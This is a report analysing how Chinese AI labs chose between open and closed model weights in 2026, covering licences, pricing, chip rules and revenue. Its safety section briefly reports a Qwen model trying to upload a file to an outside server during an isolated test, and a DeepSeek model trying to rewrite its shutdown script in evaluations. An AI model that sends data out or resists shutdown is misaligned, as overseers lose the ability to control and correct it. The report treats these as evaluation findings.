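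The lab can't set its share too high, though. A host with costs of $2,300 instead of $2,000 would lose money at $3,200 after paying 30 per cent, and would do better to sell a model with an MIT licence. Hosts therefore have a reason to bargain, which may be why Moonshot's figure is "up to" 30 per cent.

### The talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google

On August 26 Reuters reported that Moonshot was negotiating with the three largest American cloud companies, Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Three people familiar with the talks said Moonshot wanted up to 30 per cent of the revenue from K3-related services. They said the talks were at an early stage and might not lead to a deal (*Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Google, Amazon over Kimi K3*, Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post). The companies hadn't settled how to split the revenue, what data Moonshot could see, or how to audit the number of tokens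 sold.

The Next Web's *Moonshot AI wants 30% of what US clouds earn from Kimi K3* calls the demand aggressive and points out that the platform usually takes a cut and the developer keeps the rest. Moonshot would get the smaller share of the revenue, but the cloud company would have to pay for the chips out of its own share. In the $3,200 example, the cloud company keeps $2,240 and spends $2,000 of it on computing. AGI-Signal reports that people in the industry had thought 20 per cent was the most a developer could expect.

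Auditing is fairly simple for a company such as Together, which sells models mainly by the token. Moonshot needs to know how many K3 tokens the company sold and at what price. But the big cloud companies sell to large businesses through annual contracts that combine AI models with storage, databases and ordinary computing, often at a discount. K3 might be a small part of a contract worth tens of millions of dollars.

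Suppose a business pays a cloud company $10 million for services with a list price of $12.5 million, including $1 million of K3. If the cloud company spreads the 20 per cent discount evenly, its K3 revenue is $800,000 and Moonshot's 30 per cent share is $240,000. If it records a 50 per cent discount on K3 and a smaller one on everything else, the customer still pays $10 million, but the K3 revenue drops to $500,000 and Moonshot's share to $150,000.

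Fees for reserved capacity are even harder to divide. A business might pay a fixed monthly fee for a block of computing and run K3 on it during the day and a different model at night. It could calculate K3's share by hours, by tokens or by what each model would have cost separately, and each method would give a different answer.

A fixed fee per million tokens would avoid the argument over discounts, but The Next Web notes that the company paying the fee would also be counting the tokens. Moonshot could ask to inspect the records, but a cloud company's customers won't want a Chinese AI lab looking through them. Reporting only monthly totals would protect the customers' data, but Moonshot would have to trust the figures.

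Politics was another obstacle. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, had said in July that he might put Moonshot on a trade blacklist. American officials accused the company of using Anthropic's Fable to help create K3 and of acquiring Nvidia chips illegally. Moonshot denied that K3's performance came from distillation and attributed it to changes in the model's architecture.

Interconnected argues that the new licence made Moonshot more vulnerable to such measures. Previously, an American host could download a Kimi model and sell it without dealing with Moonshot. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has argued that courts might not let the government ban this, because a download could count as a transfer of information, which is exempt from some controls. But a revenue-sharing contract is plainly a business transaction. The Commerce Department can block certain technology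 transactions with companies from countries it treats as adversaries, and sanctions could forbid Americans to do business with Moonshot.

A company that downloads K3 for its own staff still doesn't need a contract, so this risk applies mainly to the large hosts, the companies Moonshot most wants to charge.

### Alibaba opens a Max model

On August 3 Alibaba began selling access to Qwen3.8-Max and promised to publish its weights the following week. It charged $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, the same as the invented prices in the earlier example. The customer in that example would therefore pay $3,200, a fifth less than for Qwen3.7-Max and just over half the $6,000 that Moonshot charged for K3.

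Qwen3.8-Max had a low price per token but wasn't cheap to use, because it used more tokens than its rivals to do the same work, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. It cost Artificial Analysis $1.13 per task, compared with $0.86 for K3 and $0.54 for Qwen3.7-Max. Fortune's *Alibaba says its latest Qwen AI model beats Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) reported Alibaba's claim that the new model beat K3 on key benchmarks, but Artificial Analysis scored K3 slightly higher, at 60 to 58.

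Qwen's log lists August 12 as the release date for the weights, a day before the date Lü gives. By either date, Alibaba had been the only seller for a little over a week. This was the first time it had released the weights of a Max model.

The release came with a new licence. According to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0* (2026), a business that offers model-as-a-service or an "AI work assistant" needs a separate licence if its aggregate revenue exceeds $50 million in any 12 consecutive months. Internal use is exempt, as are certain single-purpose and non-productivity tools. Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026) adds that the licence has no explicit geographic restrictions.

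The threshold was higher than the $20 million Lü had reported from market talk. A host with $30 million in revenue can sell Qwen3.8-Max without an agreement but needs one for K3.

The clause about work assistants also makes Alibaba's licence stricter. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* interprets it as covering coding assistants, so a large enough software company would need an agreement with Alibaba to build Qwen into one. Moonshot doesn't require an agreement just for building K3 into a programming assistant. A company like Cursor, which built its programming model on Kimi K2.5, might therefore have to pay to use Qwen. Alibaba was launching its own workplace assistant, QwenWork, at the same time, so the clause also lets it charge companies that use Qwen to compete with that product.

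| Model | Who needs a separate agreement | Revenue that counts | Who must display the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2, July 2025 | Nobody | – | Products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue |
| MiniMax M3, June 2026 | Commercial users above $20 million a year | From the products or services that use M3 | All commercial users |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Groups with a model-as-a-service business, above $20 million in 12 months | All revenue of the company and its affiliates | Same thresholds as K2 |
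| Qwen3.8-Max, August 2026 | Model-as-a-service and AI work assistant businesses, above $50 million in 12 months | Aggregate revenue | Same thresholds as K2 |

### What the download leaves out

Alibaba also kept image and video input for its hosted version of Qwen3.8-Max, while the downloadable version handles only text. Alibaba trained the model on text and images together, so it evidently chose not to publish the part that processes images. Moonshot's downloadable K3 does accept images.

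The downloadable model also has to reason before every answer. On Alibaba's service, customers can turn this off, which saves money on simple jobs. Suppose a shop uses the model to sort a million emails a month into complaints and questions. Each answer needs only one word, but 500 tokens of reasoning per email would add 500 million output tokens a month, which would cost $3,000 at $6 per million.

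The hosted version accepts a million tokens at once by default and includes built-in tools. The downloadable model accepts 262,144 by default, although Qwen says users can extend this to about a million. In its instructions for the model, Qwen recommends using the API for easier integration.

These limits affect everyone who downloads the model, including the small companies and internal users that the licence exempts from the charge. They also protect Alibaba's sales without auditing anyone. A host can pay Alibaba its share and still be unable to offer customers the same product.

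Two days after the large model, Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B, which can run on a good laptop, accepts images and has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. It beat the closed Qwen3.7-Plus in Alibaba's own tests, according to *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things* (Willison, 2026). By August, customers who had been paying for Plus in the spring could get a higher-scoring model for free, so Alibaba had little time to earn money from keeping Plus closed.

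eWeek sees the small model as a way to attract developers who will eventually need the large one and have to pay for it. That may be part of the plan, but eWeek exaggerates when it says that growing companies will inevitably run into the $50 million threshold. A company that uses Qwen3.8-Max internally, or in a product that isn't a work assistant, can become as large as it likes without needing the separate licence. It may still choose to pay Alibaba for the hosted version, because running a model with 2.4 trillion weights is expensive.

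### Why Alibaba changed course

Alibaba has said very little about why it opened Qwen3.8-Max. In its August 3 announcement, it promised the weights without giving a reason. On its page for the downloadable model, Qwen says only that the release follows "widespread community adoption" of the Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 models. That explains why Alibaba might want to publish another open model, but not why it opened a Max model after keeping the whole line closed for a year and a half.

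Most outside explanations point to Kimi K3. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* describes the release as Alibaba's answer to Moonshot, and the timing supports this, since Moonshot launched K3 on July 16 and Alibaba promised an open flagship on July 19. Alibaba could have changed its release plan in those three days, though it must have started training the model earlier. A closed Qwen3.8-Max would have had to compete with an open model that scored slightly higher and that customers could buy from several hosts.

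The licence is further evidence that Alibaba was watching Moonshot. It has the same branding thresholds as K3's, a similar charge for model-as-a-service and the same exemption for internal use. On August 7, before the weights came out, two people familiar with Alibaba's plans told Reuters that it wanted a share of large users' revenue but was still discussing the percentage. Moonshot had given Alibaba an example of how to publish a flagship model and still charge for it, though that doesn't prove K3 was why Alibaba wanted to publish one.

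Xi Jinping endorsed openness in the same month, so the timing fits that explanation just as well. Alibaba may also have seen that it no longer had to keep its models closed to get paid. Its chief executive had said in May that the company couldn't meet demand for tokens. Like Moonshot, it could earn more by letting other hosts serve some of the customers and charging those hosts.

Pressure from K3 seems to best explain why Alibaba opened this particular model, because K3, which had open weights, had just overtaken Alibaba's paid flagship. Xi's speech would have given Alibaba a reason to announce the decision at once. Neither required Alibaba to stop seeking revenue, and the licence and the missing features suggest that it hadn't stopped.

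## Alibaba closes its flagship again, September to December 2026

Alibaba's release of the Qwen3.8-Max weights was an exception. Three months later, on November 11, 2026, the company previewed a successor, Qwen4-Max, and put it on general sale on November 16, according to TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026). Customers can use Qwen4-Max through Alibaba's API or apps, such as the workplace assistant QwenWork, but they can't download it.

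Alibaba doesn't seem to have said why it closed its flagship again. In *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델*, a post on a Korean developers' forum, Park (박, 2026) went through the launch announcement and found nothing about the Max weights. In the announcement's last paragraph, Alibaba promised that smaller Qwen4 models would be open source, but gave no sizes or dates. Any explanation of the closure is therefore an inference from what Alibaba and its competitors did.

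### A cheaper flagship and a free small model

Alibaba charges $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens for Qwen4-Max (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max flagship AI model without open weights*). That is a quarter less than it charged for Qwen3.8-Max. The customer in the earlier example would pay $2,400 a month instead of $3,200.

The saving on a whole task is larger, because Qwen4-Max also uses fewer tokens. On Work360, Alibaba's internal test of office work, the average cost of a task fell from $4.43 to $1.67, or 62 per cent. (In yuan it fell by 58 per cent, apparently because Alibaba had been charging overseas customers slightly more than Chinese ones.)

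Agents benefit most from the new prices because Alibaba gives a large discount on "cached" input, the text an agent has already read. *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (Zhang, 2026) puts the overseas price of cached input for Qwen3.8-Max at $0.25 per million tokens. Park reports a 70 per cent cut, which brings the price down to about $0.075. The agent in the earlier example reads a million tokens and writes 25,000 to fix a fault in a program. If 90 per cent of its input is cached, the job costs about 58 cents with Qwen3.8-Max and 33 cents at the new prices. If Qwen4-Max also needs 35 per cent fewer tokens, the cost drops to 21 cents, a saving of 63 per cent, which is close to the figure Alibaba reports.

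The new model, which was closed and paid, came first in four of the 16 tests that Alibaba published. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, it scored 75.7, just ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 74.2. But on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at the command line, it scored 48.5, well behind Moonshot's downloadable Kimi K3.1 at 67.2.

Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B, the first of the promised small models, on December 4 under the Apache 2.0 licence, as TechNode reported in *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). It accepts text, images and video. A compressed version needs only 18 gigabytes of memory, so it can run on a good laptop, according to 智东西's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026). Many developers had been hoping for a successor to the popular Qwen3.8-27B, but Alibaba had not yet released one.

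Alibaba reports that the small model scored 61.8 on DeepSWE, about four-fifths of the flagship's score. Its hosted version costs 0.4 yuan per million input tokens and 2.4 yuan per million output tokens, so the customer with the $2,400 bill would pay about $130. Plenty of customers will find the small model good enough, so Alibaba has to earn its money on Qwen4-Max from the rest.

### What the other developers published

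Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro on sale on October 23 at $2 and $10, a third less than K3, and released the weights on November 5. At launch, Artificial Analysis ranked it behind only Claude Opus 5.5, according to Willison. It was therefore closer to the best American models than any open-weight model Alibaba had released. If Moonshot kept K3's licence terms, the largest hosts still need an agreement to sell it.

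MiniMax launched its M4 flagship on December 3, and Artificial Analysis gave it the same score as K3.1 Pro, according to IT之家's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026). The weights were not available at launch. TrustList's *MiniMax M4* reports that MiniMax promised to release them after internal and outside safety tests, which it hoped to finish within weeks.

| Model | On sale | Weights by December 5 | Price per million tokens, input and output | Monthly bill in the example |
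|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | October 23 | Open since November 5 | $2.00 and $10.00 | $4,000 |
| Qwen4-Max (Alibaba) | November 16 | Closed, none promised | $1.50 and $4.50 | $2,400 |
| MiniMax M4 | December 3 | Promised | $0.80 and $3.10 | $1,420 |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B (Alibaba) | December 4 | Open | About $0.06 and $0.36 | About $130 |

DeepSeek restated its commitment to open weights on December 3, but said its most capable models would have to pass extra safety checks first. Tencent launched a cheaper model, Hy4 flash, on the same day as Qwen4-Max. According to the Chinese news site Guancha, Tencent also announced it would reduce its advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, to lower the risks of publishing their weights.

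Alibaba's launch post compares how well several models, including GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro, predict text before their final training. This is difficult to measure without the weights, so Zhipu had probably published those of GLM-5.3 by November. Alibaba was using its rivals' openness to test its own model, and the rivals can't easily do the same with Qwen4-Max.

The companies' businesses explain some of the difference. Alibaba has its own data centres, a large sales force and thousands of cloud customers, so it can sell a closed model without other hosts. Moonshot turned customers away in July because it was short of chips, and it needs American hosts to reach companies that avoid Chinese servers. MiniMax titled its announcement of M4 "The Intelligence Frontier Under Compute Constraints". DeepSeek was also short of capacity, and its users were hitting chat limits in mid-November.

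Owning a cloud doesn't force a company to close its models, though. Tencent owns one too, and it was preparing for the risks of open releases. Alibaba was short of chips in May but still opened its flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, in August. Its cloud business sets it apart from the start-ups and helps explain why it closed Qwen4-Max, but would have explained closing Qwen3.8-Max equally well.

### Cutting prices to earn more

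Qwen4-Max is probably cheaper to run, which would explain why Alibaba sells it for less than an open model even if it closed Qwen4-Max to make money. Qwen4-Max uses 71 billion of its 2.4 trillion weights for each token, while Qwen3.8-Max used 95 billion, so it needs roughly a quarter less computation. According to *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with training, attention optimizations* (Deutscher, 2026), it also has a new way of handling long texts that lowers hardware costs further by skipping parts that don't matter to the question.

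The customer with the $3,200 bill cost Alibaba $2,000 in computing. Suppose each token now costs a quarter less to produce, and the customer needs 30 per cent fewer tokens for the same work.

| | Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen4-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly bill | $3,200 | $1,680 |
| Cost of computing | $2,000 | $1,050 |
| Alibaba clears | $1,200 | $630 |
| Customers the same chips can serve | 100 | 190 |
| Alibaba clears in total | $120,000 | About $120,000 |

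Alibaba makes about half as much from each customer but can serve nearly twice as many. It loses nothing from the price cut if it finds another 90 customers, or if the first 100 use the spare capacity. If demand stayed the same, its profit would be only $63,000, plus whatever it could earn from the idle chips. If the cost per token fell by 40 per cent instead of 25, the same chips would serve 238 customers and the profit would be about $200,000. Alibaba's chief executive said in May that customers were queuing for tokens, so the company had reason to expect demand to fill the extra capacity.

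This also explains why Alibaba might want to be the only seller. With open weights, other hosts could run the model just as cheaply, and some of the 90 new customers would go to them. Alibaba could charge large hosts for the right to sell the model, as it did in August. But that arrangement is most useful to a company with too few chips, and Qwen4-Max needs about half as many for the same work.

Alibaba kept back the large trained model, which is the part customers pay for. It probably isn't trying to keep the design secret, because Qwen4-35B-A3B uses the same new architecture and anyone can study it.

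The events of August don't fit this explanation well. Alibaba seemed to open Qwen3.8-Max because Moonshot's K3 was about to be freely available, but it kept its flagship closed in November even though K3.1 Pro was already available. One difference is that Qwen3.8-Max cost more per finished task than K3, despite its lower price per token. Qwen4-Max may have fixed that, allowing Alibaba to compete on price alone. The other difference is that Alibaba promised the August weights days after Xi Jinping gave a speech endorsing openness, and no such speech preceded the November launch. Xi's speech therefore seems a more likely reason for the August release than it did at the time, and competition from K3 seems slightly less likely.

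Revenue is still the best-supported reason for closing Qwen4-Max. It fits Alibaba's sales targets, its long habit of charging for Max models and its decision to give away the small ones. If revenue is the reason, the next Max model will also be closed, with small open models following within weeks. Alibaba might release Qwen4-Max's weights once a successor is on sale, because the older model would then earn little. It would be more likely to open the successor immediately if customers were leaving for an open rival.

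### The case for a safety motive

Alibaba made safety changes to Qwen4-Max. The company removed training data that would have improved the model's ability to attack computer systems, but kept data on defensive work such as finding and fixing flaws. It also added training intended to reduce the risk of the model helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

In October, Cohere, a Canadian AI company, said that the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in an isolated environment. Cohere sells models to businesses and so competes with Qwen, but the report was still likely to worry customers. Stan presents Alibaba's changes as following this kind of scrutiny.

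Closing the flagship wouldn't do much to reassure them. A company that downloads a model can run it on an isolated machine and block any attempt to send files out. To use Qwen4-Max on its files, it has to send them to Alibaba's servers. The closure makes it harder for outsiders to run tests like Cohere's, which might spare Alibaba some embarrassment but doesn't make the model safer.

Removing the attack data also weakens the case for keeping the weights private, since it makes the model less dangerous to publish. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot, too, cut hacking data before releasing the model's weights. MiniMax reduced some of M4's cyber abilities and plans a separate edition for approved security researchers. Both companies treated these changes as preparation for an open release.

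There are good safety reasons to keep some models closed. A company that hosts a model can filter requests and replies, but the filters don't come with the download. In tests by Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script 12 per cent of the time with the provider's filters on and 40 per cent of the time without them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

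About a week after that evaluation came out, DeepSeek published a policy that shows what a safety-based decision about weights might look like. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and tests every model intended for open release without the filters. In each area, DeepSeek compares the new model with what is already available:

- At level 1, the model is weaker than the best open-weight model, and DeepSeek can publish it after ordinary checks.
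- At level 2, it matches or beats the best open model but not the leading closed ones. DeepSeek then has to check it against a set of "red lines".
- At level 3, it matches or beats the leading closed models. DeepSeek won't publish the weights unless it has documented a sufficient margin of safety.

DeepSeek's AI risk management policy requires an internal ethics committee to approve the release of weights at levels 2 and 3, according to Liu Xiaojie (刘晓洁, 2026) in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. Guancha noticed that DeepSeek had taken the document off its website by the next day, so the policy may not be final.

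Under these rules, a lab that publishes a strong model makes it easier for the next lab to do the same. By the time Qwen4-Max went on sale, anyone could download K3.1 Pro. If Qwen4-Max is weaker than K3.1 Pro at dangerous tasks, DeepSeek's policy would place it in level 1 and allow its release after ordinary checks. The Terminal-Bench scores suggest it could be weaker, although that test doesn't measure hacking or knowledge of weapons.

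Safety is therefore a poor explanation for why Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed. It would be more convincing if Alibaba published risk tests with its next flagship, said which result led it to withhold the weights, and released them once comparable models were available. Alibaba would also have to withhold a small model that failed the same tests, even if that model had little commercial value.

### Beijing's preferences

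Beijing could have pushed Alibaba in either direction. Xi had endorsed openness in July, but Reuters reported the same month that officials were discussing limits on foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. A rule against publishing those models would be a simple explanation for a closed Qwen4-Max.

The other companies' behaviour makes such a rule unlikely. Moonshot released the K3.1 Pro weights eleven days before Qwen4-Max went on sale, and on November 27 People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, began an article praising Chinese open models with that release. It would hardly have praised a breach of government policy. Alibaba also sells Qwen4-Max to foreigners at dollar prices, which a limit on foreign access would presumably prevent.

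DeepSeek took its red lines from a framework that Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute. Labs may be able to infer from the framework what officials will want later, but it is guidance on managing risk and includes no instruction to keep weights private. Officials could also have spoken to Alibaba privately, since it is much larger than Moonshot and easier to hold responsible, but there is no public evidence that they did.

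MiniMax's M4 will be an early test of whether Beijing has decided that the most capable models should stay closed. If it has, MiniMax will miss its deadline for publishing the weights, and Moonshot's next flagship will also be closed. If MiniMax publishes the weights within weeks, as promised, a general ban is very unlikely. If Beijing is instead pressing labs to release open models, the successor to Qwen4-Max should be open, and Alibaba will probably announce it soon after an official speech or meeting.

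### Washington and the November chip rule

On November 19, three days after Qwen4-Max went on general sale, a US rule on advanced AI chips in data centres outside China took effect. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), these chips need a licence if the data centre supplies significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese labs had been using data centres abroad to rent Nvidia chips they couldn't import.

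Alibaba may have seen the rule coming, but the rule gives a lab more reason to publish its weights. In the earlier example, a lab with chips for only 100 of its 300 possible customers cleared $120,000 a month with a closed model, or $312,000 if it opened the model and charged hosts 30 per cent. If the lab loses half its chips, it clears only $60,000 with the closed model. With the open one, it clears $60,000 from its own 50 customers and receives $240,000 from the hosts, a total of $300,000. The open model's total falls by only 4 per cent because American hosts can presumably keep serving the model to their customers on their own chips.

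That works only if the lab can collect its share, and Washington could block the payments too. The US Treasury Secretary had already threatened to put Moonshot on a trade blacklist. A lab facing both measures might get nothing from American hosts, though it would also have trouble selling a closed model to American customers.

The effect on training could push labs the other way. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), an article in The Business Times, cites unnamed sources who said Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all access to overseas chips. If Moonshot had to rely on one model for revenue for a year, other hosts would have much more time to undercut it, so it might want to wait much longer than two weeks before releasing the weights.

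Chinese chips could soften both effects. MiniMax used Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Alibaba's Zhenwu M890 in training M4, as Liu Xiaojie (刘晓洁, 2026) reported in *MiniMax发布旗舰模型M4*. Alibaba serves Qwen4-35B-A3B on Zhenwu chips, and in early December TechNode reported that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance were moving their chip budgets to domestic suppliers. Alibaba is in the best position of the labs because it both designs chips and rents them out. If the rule makes computing scarcer for everyone else, the start-ups will depend even more on outside hosts, while Alibaba can more easily keep its next flagship to itself.

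## What the companies earned from open and closed models

ChinaTalk argued in April that Chinese labs had to close their models because open ones couldn't earn enough to pay for computing. Zhipu and MiniMax, which listed in Hong Kong in January, have since published accounts for the first half of 2026. Zhipu's accounts are the better test of that argument because the company released the weights of its flagship models during those six months and withheld only a specialised version for agents.

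Zhipu's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 953.9 million yuan (about $142 million), five times as much as a year earlier, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). Access to its hosted models brought in 825.2 million yuan, or 86.5 per cent of the total. This was 28 times the 29.1 million yuan of a year earlier, even though customers could have bought the same models from other hosts. Between the start of the year and late August, Zhipu's average API price roughly doubled, while the number of tokens it handled grew more than fortyfold.

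Open weights therefore didn't stop Zhipu from earning revenue, but it was a long way from making a profit. Its gross margin on the API was 24.6 per cent, so about 75 of every 100 yuan went on serving customers. The remaining 203 million yuan covered less than a tenth of the 2.13 billion that Zhipu spent on research and development, and the company lost 2.07 billion yuan. (Its overall gross margin fell from 50.0 to 26.4 per cent, mainly because it used to earn most of its money from installing models on customers' own machines, which had a higher margin. The API's margin rose from just below zero.)

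MiniMax let people download its models but restricted commercial use. MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports revenue of $116.6 million, nearly four times as much as a year earlier. The API and other business services brought in $73.9 million, or 63.4 per cent, and consumer products brought in the rest. MiniMax had a gross margin of 17.9 per cent, spent $296.9 million on research and development, and lost $358.0 million. Its gross margin was no higher than Zhipu's despite its stricter terms, though the two companies sell different products.

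### A month's revenue times twelve

By late August, Zhipu's hosted models had annualized recurring revenue of about $1.6 billion, up from $1 billion in early July, according to AGI-Signal. But Zhipu's API had earned only $123 million in the first half of the year, a rate of about $250 million a year.

Both figures can be right, because ARR multiplies a recent month by twelve, while the half-year total includes the much smaller months at the beginning. Suppose API revenue was $4 million in January and grew by two-thirds every month:

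| Month | Revenue | Revenue times twelve |
|---|---|---|
| January | $4.0 million | $48 million |
| February | $6.7 million | $80 million |
| March | $11.1 million | $133 million |
| April | $18.5 million | $222 million |
| May | $30.9 million | $370 million |
| June | $51.4 million | $617 million |
| **First half** | **$122.6 million** | – |
| July | $85.7 million | $1.03 billion |
| August | $142.9 million | $1.71 billion |

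The starting figure and growth rate are invented, but the table's first-half total almost exactly matches what Zhipu reported, and its August figure is close to the reported ARR. Zhipu's actual ARR reached $1 billion slightly earlier than in the table, so growth was probably uneven.

ARR measures the current size of a business, but customers who pay by the token can leave the next month. MiniMax's revenue nevertheless later exceeded its February ARR. Stock Analysis' *MiniMax Group Earnings Call Transcripts* puts that ARR at more than $150 million, after revenue of $79 million the previous year. Revenue in the first half was equivalent to $233 million a year.

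Moonshot is private, so the main evidence of its earnings is its annual recurring revenue. This passed $100 million in early March, $200 million in May and $300 million in mid-June, with more than 70 per cent coming from the API. CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026) attributes the first figure to unnamed people who spoke to the Chinese outlet Jiemian. Moonshot reached all three figures while other companies could still sell its models without paying it, before it released Kimi K3 and began charging large hosts.

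DeepSeek is private too, and the best recent figures on it are outside estimates. Lee (2026), in the South China Morning Post, puts its gross margin at 70 to 80 per cent, in an article about a study by the research group Epoch AI. (Alibaba owns the newspaper.)

| Company | Weights of its main model | Revenue | Growth | Share from API | Gross margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Open | $142 million, first half | 400% in a year | 86.5% | 26.4% overall, 24.6% on API | $308 million |
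| MiniMax | Open, with limits on commercial use | $117 million, first half | 283% in a year | 63.4%, with other business services | 17.9% | $358 million |
| Moonshot | Open, with credit required from large products | $300 million ARR, mid-June | Tripled since early March | Over 70% | – | – |
| DeepSeek | Open | – | – | – | 70–80%, estimated | – |
| Alibaba, AI-related products | Closed until August 12, then open | $2.67 billion, September quarter | More than doubled in a year | – | – | $2.04 billion in the AI labs and apps division, June quarter |

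### What Alibaba's AI revenue includes

Alibaba's AI revenue is far larger than any of the start-ups', and it doubled in the six months after the April closures. It rose from 8.97 billion yuan in the March quarter to 12.38 billion in the June quarter, according to Alibaba's *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026), and to 17.92 billion in the September quarter, according to Securities Times' *股价巨震，阿里业绩出炉，AI、算力业务爆发* (2026).

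| Quarter of 2026 | AI-related product revenue | Growth on the previous quarter | Weights of the newest Max model |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 8.97 billion yuan | – | Closed |
| June | 12.38 billion yuan | 38% | Closed |
| September | 17.92 billion yuan | 45% | Closed until August 12, then open |

The 38 per cent growth in the June quarter does not support the closures, and the faster growth in the September quarter, when the newest Max model was open for seven of the thirteen weeks, does not support open weights. Both figures are for a total that combines AI computing, token sales (MaaS) and AI applications, according to StatementDog's *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2027 Q1 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of the August earnings call. A customer who spends a million yuan renting chips to run DeepSeek's model adds as much to that total as one who spends a million on Qwen tokens.

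Some of the growth may have come from open-weight labs. On the November call, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, listed AI labs' demand for training and inference as a source of business, according to Wallstreetcn's transcript. A start-up that rents Alibaba's chips to train a model adds to Alibaba's AI revenue even if it then gives away the weights.

Alibaba said in August that AI made up 35 per cent of its cloud revenue, and in November that it made up 49 per cent. The August figure is a share of all cloud revenue from outside customers, while the November figure leaves out sales of computing equipment, so some of the increase comes from the change in definition.

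MaaS revenue would be a much better test. According to Digitimes, the ARR of more than 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) that Wu reported in May for models and AI software was over ten times the level of late 2025. Barchart's *Alibaba Group Q4 Earnings Call Highlights* notes that most of it came from API use. If the staff's sales targets covered the same revenue, that revenue had grown about fivefold since early April, while Alibaba was releasing closed models.

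This is the best evidence that closing models raised revenue, but labs that kept publishing their weights were also growing quickly. Moonshot's ARR doubled between March and May. Zhipu's passed Alibaba's May figure in July or August, even though Zhipu had no large cloud business and anyone could download its flagship models. Agents were increasing every lab's token sales, so Alibaba would have needed to grow much faster than its open rivals to show that closing had helped. The public figures cover different products and months, so they can't show whether it did.

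Alibaba aimed to bring this revenue to 30 billion yuan a year by the end of 2026. In November, Wu credited MaaS with part of the cloud division's growth but didn't say how much. Even if Alibaba reaches the target, the total will cover months with an open flagship and months with a closed one. Comparing the two would require monthly revenue from the Max models alone, before and after Alibaba released the weights in August, and again after the closed Qwen4-Max went on sale.

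Alibaba probably counts most token sales in its cloud division, not in its new division, AI Labs and Applications, which combines the model researchers with the Qwen app and the workplace assistant QwenWork. The new division had revenue of 3.34 billion yuan in the June quarter of 2026 and 4.44 billion in the September quarter. The same businesses had already brought in 2.88 billion in the June quarter of 2025, when MaaS sales were tiny, so most of that revenue must have come from something else.

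The division lost 13.86 billion yuan in the June quarter, before interest, tax and some other items, compared with 3.22 billion a year earlier. Its loss for the quarter was more than six times what Zhipu lost in six months. Alibaba's flagship model was closed throughout the quarter. Although the loss includes the cost of Alibaba's consumer app, closed models seem unlikely to be paying for the company's research either.

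### How to sell a model that anyone can download

A developer that publishes its weights has to give customers a reason to keep paying it. Kimi K3 is so large that most users have to pay either Moonshot or a licensed host to use it, as ChinaTechNews' *China's AI firms are winning global attention but not the profit race* (2026) noted in a summary of a New York Times article. Size protects Zhipu's revenue from GLM-5.3-Flash less, because that model has only 320 billion weights, about a ninth as many as Kimi K3.

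Zhipu's revenue from models on customers' own machines fell by a fifth in the first half, to 128.7 million yuan. The company had deliberately cut back this business, but it also reported that some of these customers had moved to the API, which charges by the token, even though they already had a working private copy.

The developer can also try to run the model better than anyone else. Zhipu has more than 100,000 Chinese chips for inference, and it wrote its own software to run GLM-5.3-Flash on them. Zhipu says the software tripled performance on the same hardware. A host that downloads the weights doesn't automatically get that software, but it may have better chips or equally good engineers.

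Labs also earn money from programming agents through cached input, which is text that an agent rereads at a discounted price. Cached input accounts for most of the billing in programming, according to AI Proem's *Inside China's AI Monetization Engine* (2026), which draws on conversations with investors and people at the labs.

This sounds odd, since cached text is so cheap, but there is a lot of it. Take the agent from the earlier example, which reads a million tokens and writes 25,000, at Qwen3.8-Max's prices of $2 for new input, $0.25 for cached input and $6 for output:

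| | 90 per cent cached | 98 per cent cached |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $0.20 | $0.04 |
| Cached input | $0.23 | $0.25 |
| Output | $0.15 | $0.15 |
| Total | $0.58 | $0.44 |

When 98 per cent of the text is cached, the cached text makes up more than half the bill. The host avoids most of the computation on that text, so its margin can be high even when it charges an eighth of the normal price.

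Caching also discourages customers from switching hosts in the middle of a job, because the new host has to process everything from the beginning. In the example, a new host would charge $2 to process the million tokens at full price, several times the price of the whole job. But this helps whichever host the customer already uses, whether or not it made the model.

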